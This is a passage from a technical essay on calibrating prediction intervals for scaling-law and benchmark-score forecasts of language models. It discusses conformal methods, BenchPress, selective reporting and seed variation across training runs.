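Coverage falls further when the forecaster's bias at the target scale is larger relative to the scatter of the calibration errors. Suppose that signed log errors on the calibration runs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that q gives exactly 90% coverage there. A bias of σ at the target scale then reduces coverage to 74%, a bias of 2σ to 36%, and a bias of 3σ to 9%. The same bias therefore reduces coverage more when the curve fits the calibration runs tightly, because σ is smaller.

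Bukkapatnam and Karuturi state a similar condition for least-squares intervals, which they say fall below their nominal coverage once the extrapolation distance exceeds the scale of the training residuals. Conformal intervals calibrated only on smaller runs have the same weakness. A simulation can be designed so that errors are exchangeable across scales, but for real models that assumption needs evidence.

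### Errors within and beyond the fitted range

Bryant and Liu measured each curve's error in two ways. In one test, they left out a random 20% of the runs at a time, as a developer does when choosing a calibration set at random. In the other, they left out the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The table gives the typical error in log loss for the Chinchilla law on all nine of their collections.

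| Collection | Random runs left out | Highest-compute runs left out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.230 | 0.331 | 1.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.129 | 0.156 | 1.2 |
| Fluid flow | 0.273 | 0.322 | 1.2 |
| Children's stories | 0.138 | 0.167 | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | 0.017 | 0.023 | 1.4 |
| Muennighoff (repeated data) | 0.204 | 0.093 | 0.5 |
| Gadre (long training) | 0.027 | 0.037 | 1.4 |
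| Porian | 0.064 | 0.098 | 1.5 |
| Farseer | 0.009 | 0.022 | 2.4 |

In eight of the nine collections, errors were 1.2 to 2.4 times as large beyond the fitted range as within it. In the ninth, many runs train on the same data several times, and the runs that the law fits worst are evidently not the ones that used the most compute. The largest increase is on Farseer, which has the most language-model runs and the smallest errors within its range. An interval calibrated on random Farseer runs would be less than half as wide as it should be.

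A better curve reduces the errors, but it doesn't always reduce how much they increase between random runs and the highest-compute runs. On the children's stories, the error of Bryant and Liu's own eight-constant law rose from 0.076 to 0.183.

These tests go only a short way beyond the fitted runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered losses from 485 language models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. In one experiment, they took the model-size constants from another study and fitted only the remaining constants to a smaller model from the target's family. Forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model were off by 37% when the smaller model had 8.7 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 15% when it had 30 billion. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error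 of 18% across all families.

The error depends on more than the distance of the extrapolation. In the same experiment, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model forecast the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. When Choshen and colleagues fitted a complete law to Pythia, it still gave reliable forecasts for a model 34 times larger than those in the fit. Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecasts worse, because that model had turned out unusually well or badly. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by up to about 4% in loss, which Choshen and colleagues treat as the best achievable accuracy.

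With such a collection, the developer could calibrate more defensibly by treating each model family as one case, forecasting its largest model from models several times smaller, and recording one error per family. With 40 families, a 90% interval would use the 37th smallest error. The errors would then come from extrapolations about as long as the new one. This method requires the families to be exchangeable, but not the scales within a family. That is still a strong assumption, since training recipes change over time, but it doesn't automatically fail whenever the target is the largest model.

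### Moving the cut along the compute axis

A developer with only one family can imitate extrapolation within it. Bryant and Liu do this in seven steps:

1. Sort the past runs along the axis of extrapolation, for example by compute.
2. Make a cut after the lowest 40%.
3. Fit the curve to the runs below the cut.
4. Divide the runs above the cut into slices of 10%.
5. Forecast the loss of every run in every slice.
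6. Record each signed error, r = ln(forecast) − ln(actual loss).
7. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat steps 3 to 6, stopping once the cut has passed 85%.

They then pool the errors and set each end of the interval separately, with a 5% miss rate on each side. If q₊ is the error near the top of the sorted list and q₋ is the error near the bottom, the 90% interval runs from f·e^(−q₊) to f·e^(−q₋), where f is the new forecast from a fit to all the past runs. The slices don't affect the pooled result, but a developer could use them to calibrate separately for short and long extrapolations.

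This fixes the example with the missing floor. Suppose the developer fits one line to the first two compute levels and another to the first three. The first line forecasts the loss 10% too low at the third level and 25% too low at the fourth, and the second forecasts it 14% too low at the fourth. Dividing the forecast of 1.78 by 0.9 and by 0.75 gives an interval from 1.98 to 2.37, which contains the true loss of 2.125. The whole interval lies above the forecast because every past extrapolation was too low.

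The procedure does not carry the finite-sample guarantee, partly because the rank formula treats the errors as separate cases when many come from the same runs. With 100 past runs, there are ten cuts and 375 errors, but these errors come from only 60 runs, and the 15 largest runs appear ten times each. The upper error q₊ is the 358th of the 375, with 17 errors above it. Two unusual runs among the top 15 would supply 20 errors, so those two runs could determine one end of the interval. The fits also overlap, since each includes all the runs used in the previous one.

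Using each run only once would remove the repetition, but the main difficulty would remain because the target lies beyond all the runs. The pooled errors come from extrapolations of many lengths and from fits to as few as 40% of the runs. The smallest collection has 31 runs after Bryant and Liu set aside the four most expensive, so the first cut leaves about 12 for fitting a law with up to eight constants. Fits to so few runs are less accurate than the final one, which tends to make the interval too wide. The interval tends to be too narrow if the target is further from the past runs than they are from one another. These effects may cancel, but no theorem guarantees that they do.

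Bryant and Liu plot the resulting 90% bands for three collections. For every curve, the bands are wider on the children's stories, which are hard to model, than on the Chinchilla data. The third test uses seven large Farseer models with 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as any of the 400 runs in the fit. The forecasts from Bryant and Liu's curve and from Farseer's own were close to the actual losses and had narrow bands, while the Chinchilla law's forecasts were too high and had a wider band.

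They do not report the share of held-out runs that fell inside the bands, so the plots illustrate the bands without measuring their coverage. Seven models would be too few to measure it anyway. If the true coverage were only 80%, there would still be a 21% chance that all seven losses fell inside, and a higher chance if their errors tend to go in the same direction.

### From loss to benchmark score

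Most developers care more about benchmark scores than about loss, and they commonly forecast those scores in two stages. They first fit a curve from compute to a loss, often the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers. They then fit a second curve from that loss to accuracy, usually a straight line or an S-shaped logistic curve. Meta used this approach for Llama 3.

Krajewski and colleagues propose forecasting the score directly from compute. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. For a test where guessing gets a share g right, the rescaled accuracy is Q = (accuracy − g)/(1 − g). The law is then

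−ln Q = A/C^α

with two constants to fit for each benchmark. Suppose models score 55% on a four-option test at one compute budget and 70% at ten times that budget. Their Q values are 0.4 and 0.6, and −ln Q falls from 0.92 to 0.51. The next tenfold increase reduces it by the same factor, to 0.28, for a forecast accuracy of 81%.

In one study, researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and evaluated them on 12 benchmarks. To compare forecasting approaches, they fitted each one to runs below a compute threshold and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

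| Forecaster | Mean absolute error (points) | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, with one change of slope | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, logistic curve | 4.7 | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors. The second curve multiplies any error in the forecast loss by the curve's slope. If accuracy changes by 1.5 points for every 0.01 of loss, as it may in the steep middle of a logistic curve, a loss error of 0.02 becomes an accuracy error of 3 points, and the second curve then adds its own error. Near the flat ends of the curve, the same loss error has almost no effect on accuracy.

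They also write that two-stage forecasters often fit the training data better but extrapolate worse. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, this was true of the logistic version compared with the direct law that allows a change of slope. But averaged over the benchmarks, both two-stage forecasters fitted the training data less well than either direct law. Poorly chosen curves may therefore explain part of why two-stage forecasters extrapolate worse, and the experiment does not separate this effect from compounding.

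A developer can measure the error from each stage separately. *Modular and Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Sequential Models via Residual Decomposition* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) defines two errors for each calibration case. In benchmark terms, R₂ is the accuracy error when the second curve, which converts loss to accuracy, receives the model's true loss. ΔR₁ is how much the size of that error changes when the curve receives the forecast loss instead. The total error R is at most ΔR₁ + R₂.

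Suppose a model scores 70%. The second curve gives 68% from the model's true loss and 63% from its forecast loss. The second-stage error R₂ is then 2 points and the total error R is 7. The first stage adds the remaining 5 points, ΔR₁, so it accounts for most of the error.

The interval extends on each side of the forecast by a high quantile of the ΔR₁ values plus a high quantile of the R₂ values. If the cases are exchangeable and each quantile is set for 95%, coverage is at least 90%. The interval is usually wider than an ordinary conformal interval because it adds two large errors that may not occur together. It also requires at least 19 calibration models instead of nine. The two scores help the developer tell which part of the forecast failed. ΔR₁ usually grows if the scaling law for loss fails at large scale, and R₂ grows if the link between loss and accuracy changes.

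The diagnosis can mislead when errors cancel. If the actual score is 70%, the second curve might give 73% from the true loss and 67% from the forecast loss. Both errors are then 3 points and ΔR₁ is zero, although the first stage moved the forecast by 6 points. Zhang, Amin and Perakis tested the method on artificial, supply-chain and stock-market data, not on scaling laws.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* measured the error from the second stage alone. For comparison with its own network, it gave logistic curves each model's true future loss, which removed any error from the first stage. The accuracy forecasts were still off by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. The errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new random seeds of familiar models. The link between loss and accuracy therefore transfers poorly between model families, even when the loss is known exactly.

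Krajewski and colleagues' errors also grew outside the fitted range. A version of their law that uses model size and data separately had a mean error of 0.9 points on the runs used to fit it and 1.8 points on held-out runs with more compute or much longer training. Overfitting probably explains little of that increase, because this version has only four constants per benchmark. They acknowledge that they provide no calibrated prediction intervals and suggest bootstrap-based ones, which would still assume that the curve has the right shape.

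### Tasks without a smooth trend

Direct and two-stage forecasts both extrapolate a trend, and many tasks do not have one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how accuracy depends on loss. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, accuracy fell as models improved, alternately rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to follow, or stayed near chance before rising suddenly.

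The trend also depended on the set-up. Ten of the tasks also appear in a second collection of models, and three of them showed clearly different patterns there. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in the first collection and a clean one in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second collection, but only because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading-comprehension task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets appeared better.

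This contradicts Krajewski and colleagues less than it seems to. They used 12 widely used benchmarks, trained all the models with one recipe, and fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They also report that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Some of the irregular tasks may become smooth at larger scales, but a developer can't tell which ones from small models.

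A sudden rise in scores is the worst case for a conformal interval. Suppose 19 small calibration models all score between 24% and 27% on a four-option test, and the forecaster predicts 25% for each. No error exceeds 2 points, so any interval for the large model is at most 4 points wide. If that model has learned to solve the tasks and scores 60%, its score is more than 30 points above the interval. The moving cut doesn't help, because every earlier extrapolation succeeded.

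Intervals calibrated across tasks can cover irregular scaling on a new task if the past tasks showed it at a similar rate. A developer who first removes the irregular tasks loses this protection. The remaining errors come only from tasks that turned out to scale smoothly, and the developer can't know whether the new task will do the same until the larger model is tested.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

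Forecasting becomes easier once the large run has started. Choshen and colleagues found that a developer can generally estimate a model's final loss once training is about a third complete. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* applies the same idea to benchmark accuracy. Its network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a training run and the model's probabilities for individual words of a test text, and forecasts accuracy at later points.

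The network has 19.5 million parameters and was trained on 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each of 66 tasks in 144 training runs. The runs covered six model sizes of up to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets. The network outputs five quantiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles) rather than a single forecast, and it doesn't assume a formula for the curve. Each quantile is trained with its own penalties for forecasts that are too low or too high. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is nine times as large when the actual accuracy is above the forecast as when it is equally far below, which pushes the forecast up until about 90% of outcomes lie below it.

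The mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves that were given the true loss. The test runs included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles contained 77.6% of the actual accuracies, against a target of 80%. For a version without the word probabilities, the range contained 74.6%.

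This is the best measured coverage for real models among these studies, and it is close to the target without a conformal correction. But the figure combines all the test runs, so it may hide lower coverage on the largest or least familiar models. Forecast errors for checkpoints of the same run also tend to be in the same direction, so there are far fewer independent tests than accuracies. The developer has to pay for a fifth of the large run before getting the first forecast, so the method can help decide whether to continue the run but not whether to start it.

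The study suggests adding conformal prediction to guarantee coverage. Conformalized quantile regression would work well here because the network's errors vary greatly between tasks, from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ. Each calibration case should be a whole training run, since checkpoints from one run are not exchangeable with those of a new run. Each run then gives only one error for a forecast of final accuracy on one task, so an 80% interval needs at least four complete runs.

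The public collection behind the training data includes two more random seeds for each setting, which could supply much more calibration data. This data would calibrate the network for new runs of the same small models, but a 12-billion-parameter run would still lie outside the range of the calibration set.

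## Predicting the missing scores of released models

Forecasts are still useful after a model is released. The developer publishes scores on a few dozen benchmarks, but hundreds exist, and running the others can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. A table of models by benchmarks is therefore mostly empty, and the forecaster predicts the missing scores.

The target model already exists and usually has some scores, so the forecaster doesn't have to extrapolate to a larger scale. Exchangeability is still doubtful, because people choose which benchmarks to run and which results to publish, and because the forecast errors for one model tend to be related.

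### The BenchPress table and forecaster

Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research built such a table for *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using release announcements, technical reports, model cards and leaderboards up to May 2026. They started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and only 7.6% of the cells had a score. They merged near-duplicates, such as one model at two reasoning settings, because one score would make the other easy to predict. They then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells.

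The scores come from many test set-ups, and changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. The forecasts therefore predict the score that someone would publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

Their forecaster, BenchPress, takes the logit of each percentage score and rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, the forecast for a model on a benchmark is

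x̂ = a + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where a is the model's average over its known benchmarks, u₁ and u₂ are two numbers for the model, and v₁ and v₂ are two numbers for the benchmark. (The original formula also has terms for the overall average and the benchmark's average, but the rescaling makes them zero.) BenchPress chooses these numbers to make the squared errors on the known scores small, with a penalty on large values, and converts x̂ back to a percentage.

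A table that follows such a pattern, with two numbers per row and two per column, has rank 2. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this rank because higher ranks gave larger errors on hidden scores. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, two components explained over 90% of the variation between models, although the block with 13 benchmarks contained only six models. One component follows general ability, and the other separates coding and long-document benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics.

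In repeated tests that hid a random half of each model's known scores, the forecaster had a median absolute error of 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for always forecasting the benchmark's average. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.7 points when it was given scores from five similar models without any names, and 3.5 points when it was also given the names of the models and benchmarks. Some of that improvement may come from memorized published results.

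BenchPress also worked on other tables. Its median error was 4.4 points on an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. On a table built from the HELM leaderboard, its median error was 2.9 points, but using the benchmark's median score as the prediction was off by only 4.1 points there.

### How disagreement sets the width

To get an interval, Zeng and Papailiopoulos first train a small neural network to estimate how large the error will be in each cell. Some of its inputs measure how much BenchPress's forecast differs from those made with weaker and stronger penalties and by 12 other matrix methods. Other inputs describe the available evidence, such as the number of known scores for the model and for the benchmark, and the correlation with the most similar model.

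The method then divides each absolute error |Y − f| by the estimated error r and takes the 90th percentile of these normalized errors, q. The interval is f ± q·r.

| Inputs to the error estimate | Width at 80% | Width at 90% | Width at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 19.4 points | 27.4 points | 36.4 points |
| Evidence only | 20.4 points | 29.2 points | 38.8 points |
| Both | 19.6 points | 27.0 points | 35.4 points |

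At 90% coverage, a typical forecast of 71% has an interval from about 57% to 85%. That is too wide to separate most leading models, although BenchPress ordered two models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores differed by at least 5 points. Using disagreement alone gives almost the same interval widths as using both groups of inputs, but the combined estimate is better at identifying reliable forecasts. In the fifth of cells with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points.

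Scaling the width in this way keeps marginal coverage, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) explains. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) used this scaling when predicting human ratings of summaries from yes-or-no checklist answers. Coverage on ordinary summaries was close to the 90% target. The intervals widened as they flipped 20%, 40% and then 60% of the answers. They had no human ratings for these artificial cases, so they could not check whether the wider intervals were wide enough.

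For BenchPress, the study gives the width of the 90% intervals but not their coverage. The calibration leaves out one of 30 test rounds at a time and uses the other 29, but all the rounds hide cells from the same table, so information may leak between them. About 20,000 forecasts cover 2,604 scores, so each score appears seven or eight times. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that the network learns each estimate from other cells, but leaving out one round doesn't ensure this. If the same cells appear in the other rounds, the network may have learned the size of the error in those cells, and the intervals would be too narrow for new ones.

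### More scores on the same benchmark

A separate experiment measures interval width and coverage at the 80% level. It uses the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores and holds out ten scores on each. BenchPress receives 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the other models' scores on that benchmark, along with the rest of the table. Each benchmark's interval width comes from the prediction errors on the other 22 benchmarks.

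| Known scores on the benchmark | Median error | Coverage | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 79.9% | 32.3 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 79.8% | 25.3 points |
| 15 | 4.9 points | 80.0% | 23.3 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 79.8% | 23.0 points |

Going from five scores to ten narrows the interval by 7 points, while going from 15 to 20 narrows it by only 0.3. Scores on a new benchmark therefore become much easier to forecast once about ten models have taken it.

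The design almost guarantees that the average coverage will be close to the 80% target. By definition, 80% of the errors on all 23 benchmarks lie below their 80th percentile, and the 80th percentile of the errors on 22 of them is nearly the same. Individual benchmarks could have coverage of 50% or 100% without changing the average much. Reporting coverage for each benchmark separately would be more informative, as would testing the intervals on benchmarks released later.

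### Twenty-seven newly released models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores, and used it to forecast the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

These figures overstate the forecasts' accuracy because they count every revealed score as a forecast with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the table. With ten revealed, the median of the 21 errors is the eleventh smallest, which is the smallest error among the 11 scores that were actually forecast. This is why its median error is only 0.5 points.

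Models with many scores are affected less. With ten revealed scores, the median error was 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores, and 4.2 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have more than 60 each. For these three models, going from five revealed scores to ten reduced the error by 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is less than half. The same convention lowers the 3.9-point error that the study reports for testing a model on five well-chosen benchmarks.

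The experiment did not include intervals, so their coverage on new models is unknown. It may be lower than on hidden cells, because BenchPress forecast the newest third of the models with larger errors after fitting to the oldest third than after fitting to the middle third. The 27 models would be enough for a simple calibration, in which a developer draws one hidden score at random from each and uses the 26th smallest normalized error for a 90% interval.

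### A forecaster with assumed distributions

Cai and colleagues obtain intervals without calibration by assuming a probability distribution for each source of error. Their table combines two versions of a public leaderboard, each with six benchmarks, and contains 285 models in 170 families. There are so many families because Cai and colleagues put a fine-tuned model in a different family from its base model.

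Each of the four skills, θ, depends on the family's starting level α, the model's size s and the number t of words or word pieces in its training data:

θ = α + β₁ ln s + β₂ ln t + β₃ (ln s)(ln t)

A weighted sum of the four skills, plus a constant for the benchmark, gives a number η. The expected score is

μ = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−η))

where g is again the score from guessing. The actual score follows a beta distribution with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is a constant for each benchmark. If μ is 70% and φ is 99, the standard deviation is 4.6 points.

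The 95% interval comes from the simulation described earlier, which draws the constants from a normal distribution around their fitted values and bases the family's starting levels on the scores of its other models.

Cai and colleagues name ten test models and report that nearly all of the intervals contained the observed score, but they give no percentage. Ten models and 12 benchmarks make at most 120 intervals, and some scores were unavailable. At 95% coverage, about six of 120 intervals would miss, so "nearly all" is consistent with the target but also with intervals that are too wide. The ten models also come from only six series; Yi-1.5 and its chat version, for example, belong to the same one. If the intervals for each series all hit or all missed together, a method with 80% coverage would have a 26% chance of no misses.

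The assumptions make some forecasts possible that would be difficult with conformal prediction. The interval needs only the target model's size, its amount of training data and some smaller models from the same family, without a calibration set or any scores from the target model. It stays between 0 and 100% and can be asymmetric. If the assumptions are right, it is also valid for the particular family and model size, whereas a conformal interval has the stated coverage only on average.

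If the assumptions are wrong, the coverage is not guaranteed. All families share the same β constants, so a family that gains unusually much from extra size would get misplaced intervals. The normal distribution for the constants is accurate only with many families. The new family must also resemble the others, but Cai and colleagues describe the families as a working grouping rather than a random sample.

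The assumed skills did not give the best point forecasts either. Their mean error over all benchmarks was 7.1 points, compared with 4.8 for a simpler curve based on compute, with a separate starting level for each family.

A developer can keep the advantages of the simulation and correct its coverage with conformalized quantile regression, using one score of the largest model in each family as a calibration case. The corrected coverage then relies on the families being exchangeable instead of on the beta and normal distributions.

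### Cells, benchmarks, models or families

The conformal guarantee depends on whether the developer treats cells or whole models as exchangeable. If the cells are exchangeable, the interval is for a randomly chosen cell, and the calibration set can include every known score. If only the models are exchangeable, each model supplies one calibration case, however many scores it has.

| Exchangeable unit | Forecast it supports | Available units | Error used for a 90% interval |
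|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | a random missing score in the existing table | 2,604 | 2,345th smallest |
| Benchmark | a score on a new benchmark | 133 | 121st smallest |
| Model | a score of a new model | 84 | 77th smallest |
| Family | a score of the first model in a new family | 170 | 154th smallest |

The number of families comes from Cai and colleagues' table, and the other numbers come from BenchPress. For the last three rows, the developer can draw one score at random from each unit. The calibration must also match the conditions of the forecast. If the target model will have five known scores, the forecaster should be given only five scores for each past model whose results it predicts. If the target belongs to a new family, the forecaster must not use scores from other models in that past model's family.

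BenchPress's main intervals treat cells as exchangeable. Hiding half of a model's scores leaves it with about 15 on average, so the intervals suit models that people have already tested widely. Popular models also influence the intervals more, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributes 79 cells and a model at the minimum contributes 15. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that models with more known scores are easier to forecast, so an interval calibrated on all the cells may contain the true score too rarely for models with few known scores. The estimated error r corrects for some of this, since the number of known scores is one of its inputs.

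Another option is to calibrate each benchmark separately, as *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) does for groups of tasks. The errors for one benchmark all come from different models, so repeated scores from one model no longer count as separate cases. But each benchmark has few known scores. BenchPress keeps benchmarks with as few as eight, and a 90% interval needs at least nine.

### Scores that nobody published

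Even if the known cells are exchangeable with one another, they may not be exchangeable with the empty ones. Popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented among the known cells, and many older models have no scores on newer benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* acknowledges this pattern but does not adjust the intervals for it.

*Conformalized matrix completion* (2023) adjusts for cells' unequal chances of being known by weighting the forecast errors. If a known cell had an 80% chance of being known, there are four such cells for each missing one, so its error gets a weight of 1/4. If the chance was 10%, the weight is 9. The method then takes a weighted quantile of the errors. The coverage guarantee holds for any forecasting model when these chances are known, and it weakens gradually as estimates of the chances become less accurate.

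Selective reporting is harder to correct. If a developer withholds a score because it is low, the chance of publication depends on the score itself, and a forecaster can't determine how from the published scores alone.

Selective publication can leave a prediction interval covering none of the withheld scores. Suppose that forecast errors would follow a normal distribution if developers published everything, but that developers withhold the roughly 16% of scores that fall more than one standard deviation below the forecast. A forecaster fitted to the published scores then predicts 0.29 standard deviations too high. Its 90% interval, calibrated on published scores, extends only 0.93 standard deviations below the original forecast, so it misses every withheld score. If developers instead withhold a random half of the scores below the original forecast, an interval calibrated the same way covers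 82% of the withheld scores.

Many cells are empty because nobody ran the benchmark, so selective reporting would have less effect on coverage across all empty cells. But a buyer who wants to know why a model's announcement omits a standard benchmark is asking about the cells where selective reporting is most likely.

Public leaderboards reduce this problem because they test every submitted model on the same questions. Cai and colleagues' table still has large gaps, since only 98 of the 285 models appear on both versions of the leaderboard and each of the other 187 lacks six scores. They assume that, among models with the same skills, whether a score is missing does not depend on what it would have been, and they acknowledge that the forecasts could be biased if this assumption is wrong.

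### Forty scores of one model

Suppose a developer forecasts 40 missing scores of one model and gives each a 90% interval. On average, four intervals will miss the true score, but misses tend to cluster in certain models because some are much harder to forecast. BenchPress's typical percentage error varied about 40-fold across the 84 models. If coverage is 97.5% for four models out of five and 60% for the fifth, average coverage is still 90%, but most of the misses come from the fifth.

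| Result for 40 scores of one model | Independent misses | One hard model in five |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of no misses | 1.5% | 29% |
| Chance of ten or more misses | 0.5% | 20% |

Clustering makes a perfect set of forecasts more likely, but it also makes a very bad set 40 times as likely. It also means that 40 successful intervals for one model are weak evidence that the method works, because that model may just have been easy to predict.

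Averaging the scores doesn't remove a shared error. If the errors of 40 forecasts each have a standard deviation of 8 points and are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, it is 4.5 points. A claim that one model beats another on average can therefore be much less certain than it would be with independent errors.

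A developer who wants a 90% probability that all 40 intervals contain the true scores can set the coverage of each interval to 99.75%, because the 40 chances of a miss then add up to at most 10%. This works however the errors depend on each other, but it needs at least 399 calibration cases. If models are the exchangeable unit, the 84 models in BenchPress are too few.

A more practical method gives each past model a single nonconformity score, the largest normalized error across its benchmarks. With 84 models, q is the 77th smallest of these maxima, and the intervals f ± q·r contain all of the target model's scores at once with at least 90% probability. The errors within a model can depend on one another in any way, but the models must be exchangeable, including in which benchmarks each was tested on. Each past model should also have about as many scores as the claim covers, because the largest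 of 15 errors is usually smaller than the largest of 40.

These joint intervals are wide. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the intervals would be about 1.8 times as wide as separate 90% intervals, or roughly 50 points instead of 27. Often a weaker guarantee is enough, and the developer can then take each past model's 36th smallest of 40 normalized errors instead of the largest. The same calculation then guarantees, with 90% probability, that at least 36 of the target's 40 scores fall in their intervals.

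Cai and colleagues' simulation can also produce joint forecasts, because a developer can use the same draws of the constants and starting levels for all 12 benchmarks. But it treats a model's scores as independent once those draws are fixed, so it leaves out the effect of a training run that turns out unusually well and raises all of the model's scores. Most of the interval width comes from the final, independent draw, so the simulation will tend to predict scattered misses even where real misses cluster.

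## How far training runs and model versions are exchangeable

How close a target model comes to being exchangeable with past models depends on how it differs from them. Models that differ only in their random seed are exchangeable by design. If the target model has a new dataset, a new training method or another year of research behind it, exchangeability is an assumption, which the evidence supports in some cases and contradicts in others.

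### Runs that differ only in their seed

If a developer trains a model ten times with the same recipe and draws a new random seed each time, the ten scores are exchangeable because the runs differ only in their seeds. The forecast errors on nine runs then give a valid 90% interval for the tenth, provided the developer fixed the forecaster beforehand.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a large public collection of such runs. It adds nine runs with new seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs. The new runs use the same settings, code and data as the older ones, so each original can reasonably count as a tenth draw at its size.

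Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, but individual answers often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two runs of the same size ended with a κ of about 0.5. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25%, two such runs would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

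Most of these disagreements cancel out in the total score, but some difference remains. Suppose exactly one of two runs is right on 250 of 1,000 questions, and each run is equally likely to be the right one. Their scores then typically differ by √250, or about 16 questions (1.6 percentage points). A forecaster that knows only the recipe cannot predict this difference.

### Runs that fail

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs that had gone wrong by comparing each run's final accuracy on four tasks with that of other runs of the same size. They flagged any result more than two standard deviations from the mean and found two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss).

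Other methods identified the same two runs. This confirmation is useful because the rule can easily miss failures when there are only ten runs. If two runs fail equally badly on a task and the other eight all get the same score, each failure is exactly two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule flags neither.

Failed runs don't break exchangeability, since chance decided which seeds would fail. Suppose the two spiked runs have the largest forecast errors of the ten. If a developer picks one run at random as the target and calibrates on the other nine, the 90% interval misses only when the target has the largest error of all ten. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%, but the calibration set always includes at least one spiked run, so a spiked run's error always sets the interval's width.

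Deleting the two spiked runs would make the interval much shorter but reduce coverage to 70%. The target is itself a spiked run 20% of the time, and the interval then misses it. The other 80% of the time, the developer calibrates on the seven other normal runs, and an interval set by their largest error covers the target with probability 7/8. For the deletion to be valid, the same rule would have to apply to the target run.

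It is less clear whether failures are equally common at every size. Both failures occurred at the largest size, but two failures placed at random among the 50 runs would share a size 18% of the time. This is weak evidence that larger models fail more often, and a reason not to calibrate intervals for a large model on the seed variation of small ones.

Seeds can also split the runs into two groups. Suppose 80% of runs learn a skill and score about 60%, while the rest stay at 25%. With nine calibration runs, there is a 13% chance that all nine succeed, and the interval then misses the next failure. In the other 87% of cases, at least one calibration run fails, and a symmetric interval around a forecast of 60% must extend from 25% to 95%. That range includes scores no run gets, such as 40%.

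Full conformal prediction can give a more informative result here if each run's nonconformity score is the distance from its benchmark result to the nearest other run's. If at least two past runs failed and at least two succeeded, the prediction set can be two short intervals, one near 25% and one near 60%. This method treats all the runs alike, so it keeps the coverage guarantee.

Repeated runs are rare at larger scales. The largest set that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 210 billion tokens (words or word pieces), but the researchers who trained them did not release the checkpoints. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves later training. They trained two of their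 3-billion-parameter recipes with three seeds each and every other configuration once. Three runs of one recipe can support at most a 75% conformal interval for a fourth run.

### Checkpoints of one run

Each training run produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. *PolyPythias* has 154 per run, or about 7,700 in total. Counting each one as a separate case would give a developer more data, but their errors are closely related because each checkpoint is trained from the weights of the one before it. Scores also tend to rise during training, so the order of the checkpoints matters.

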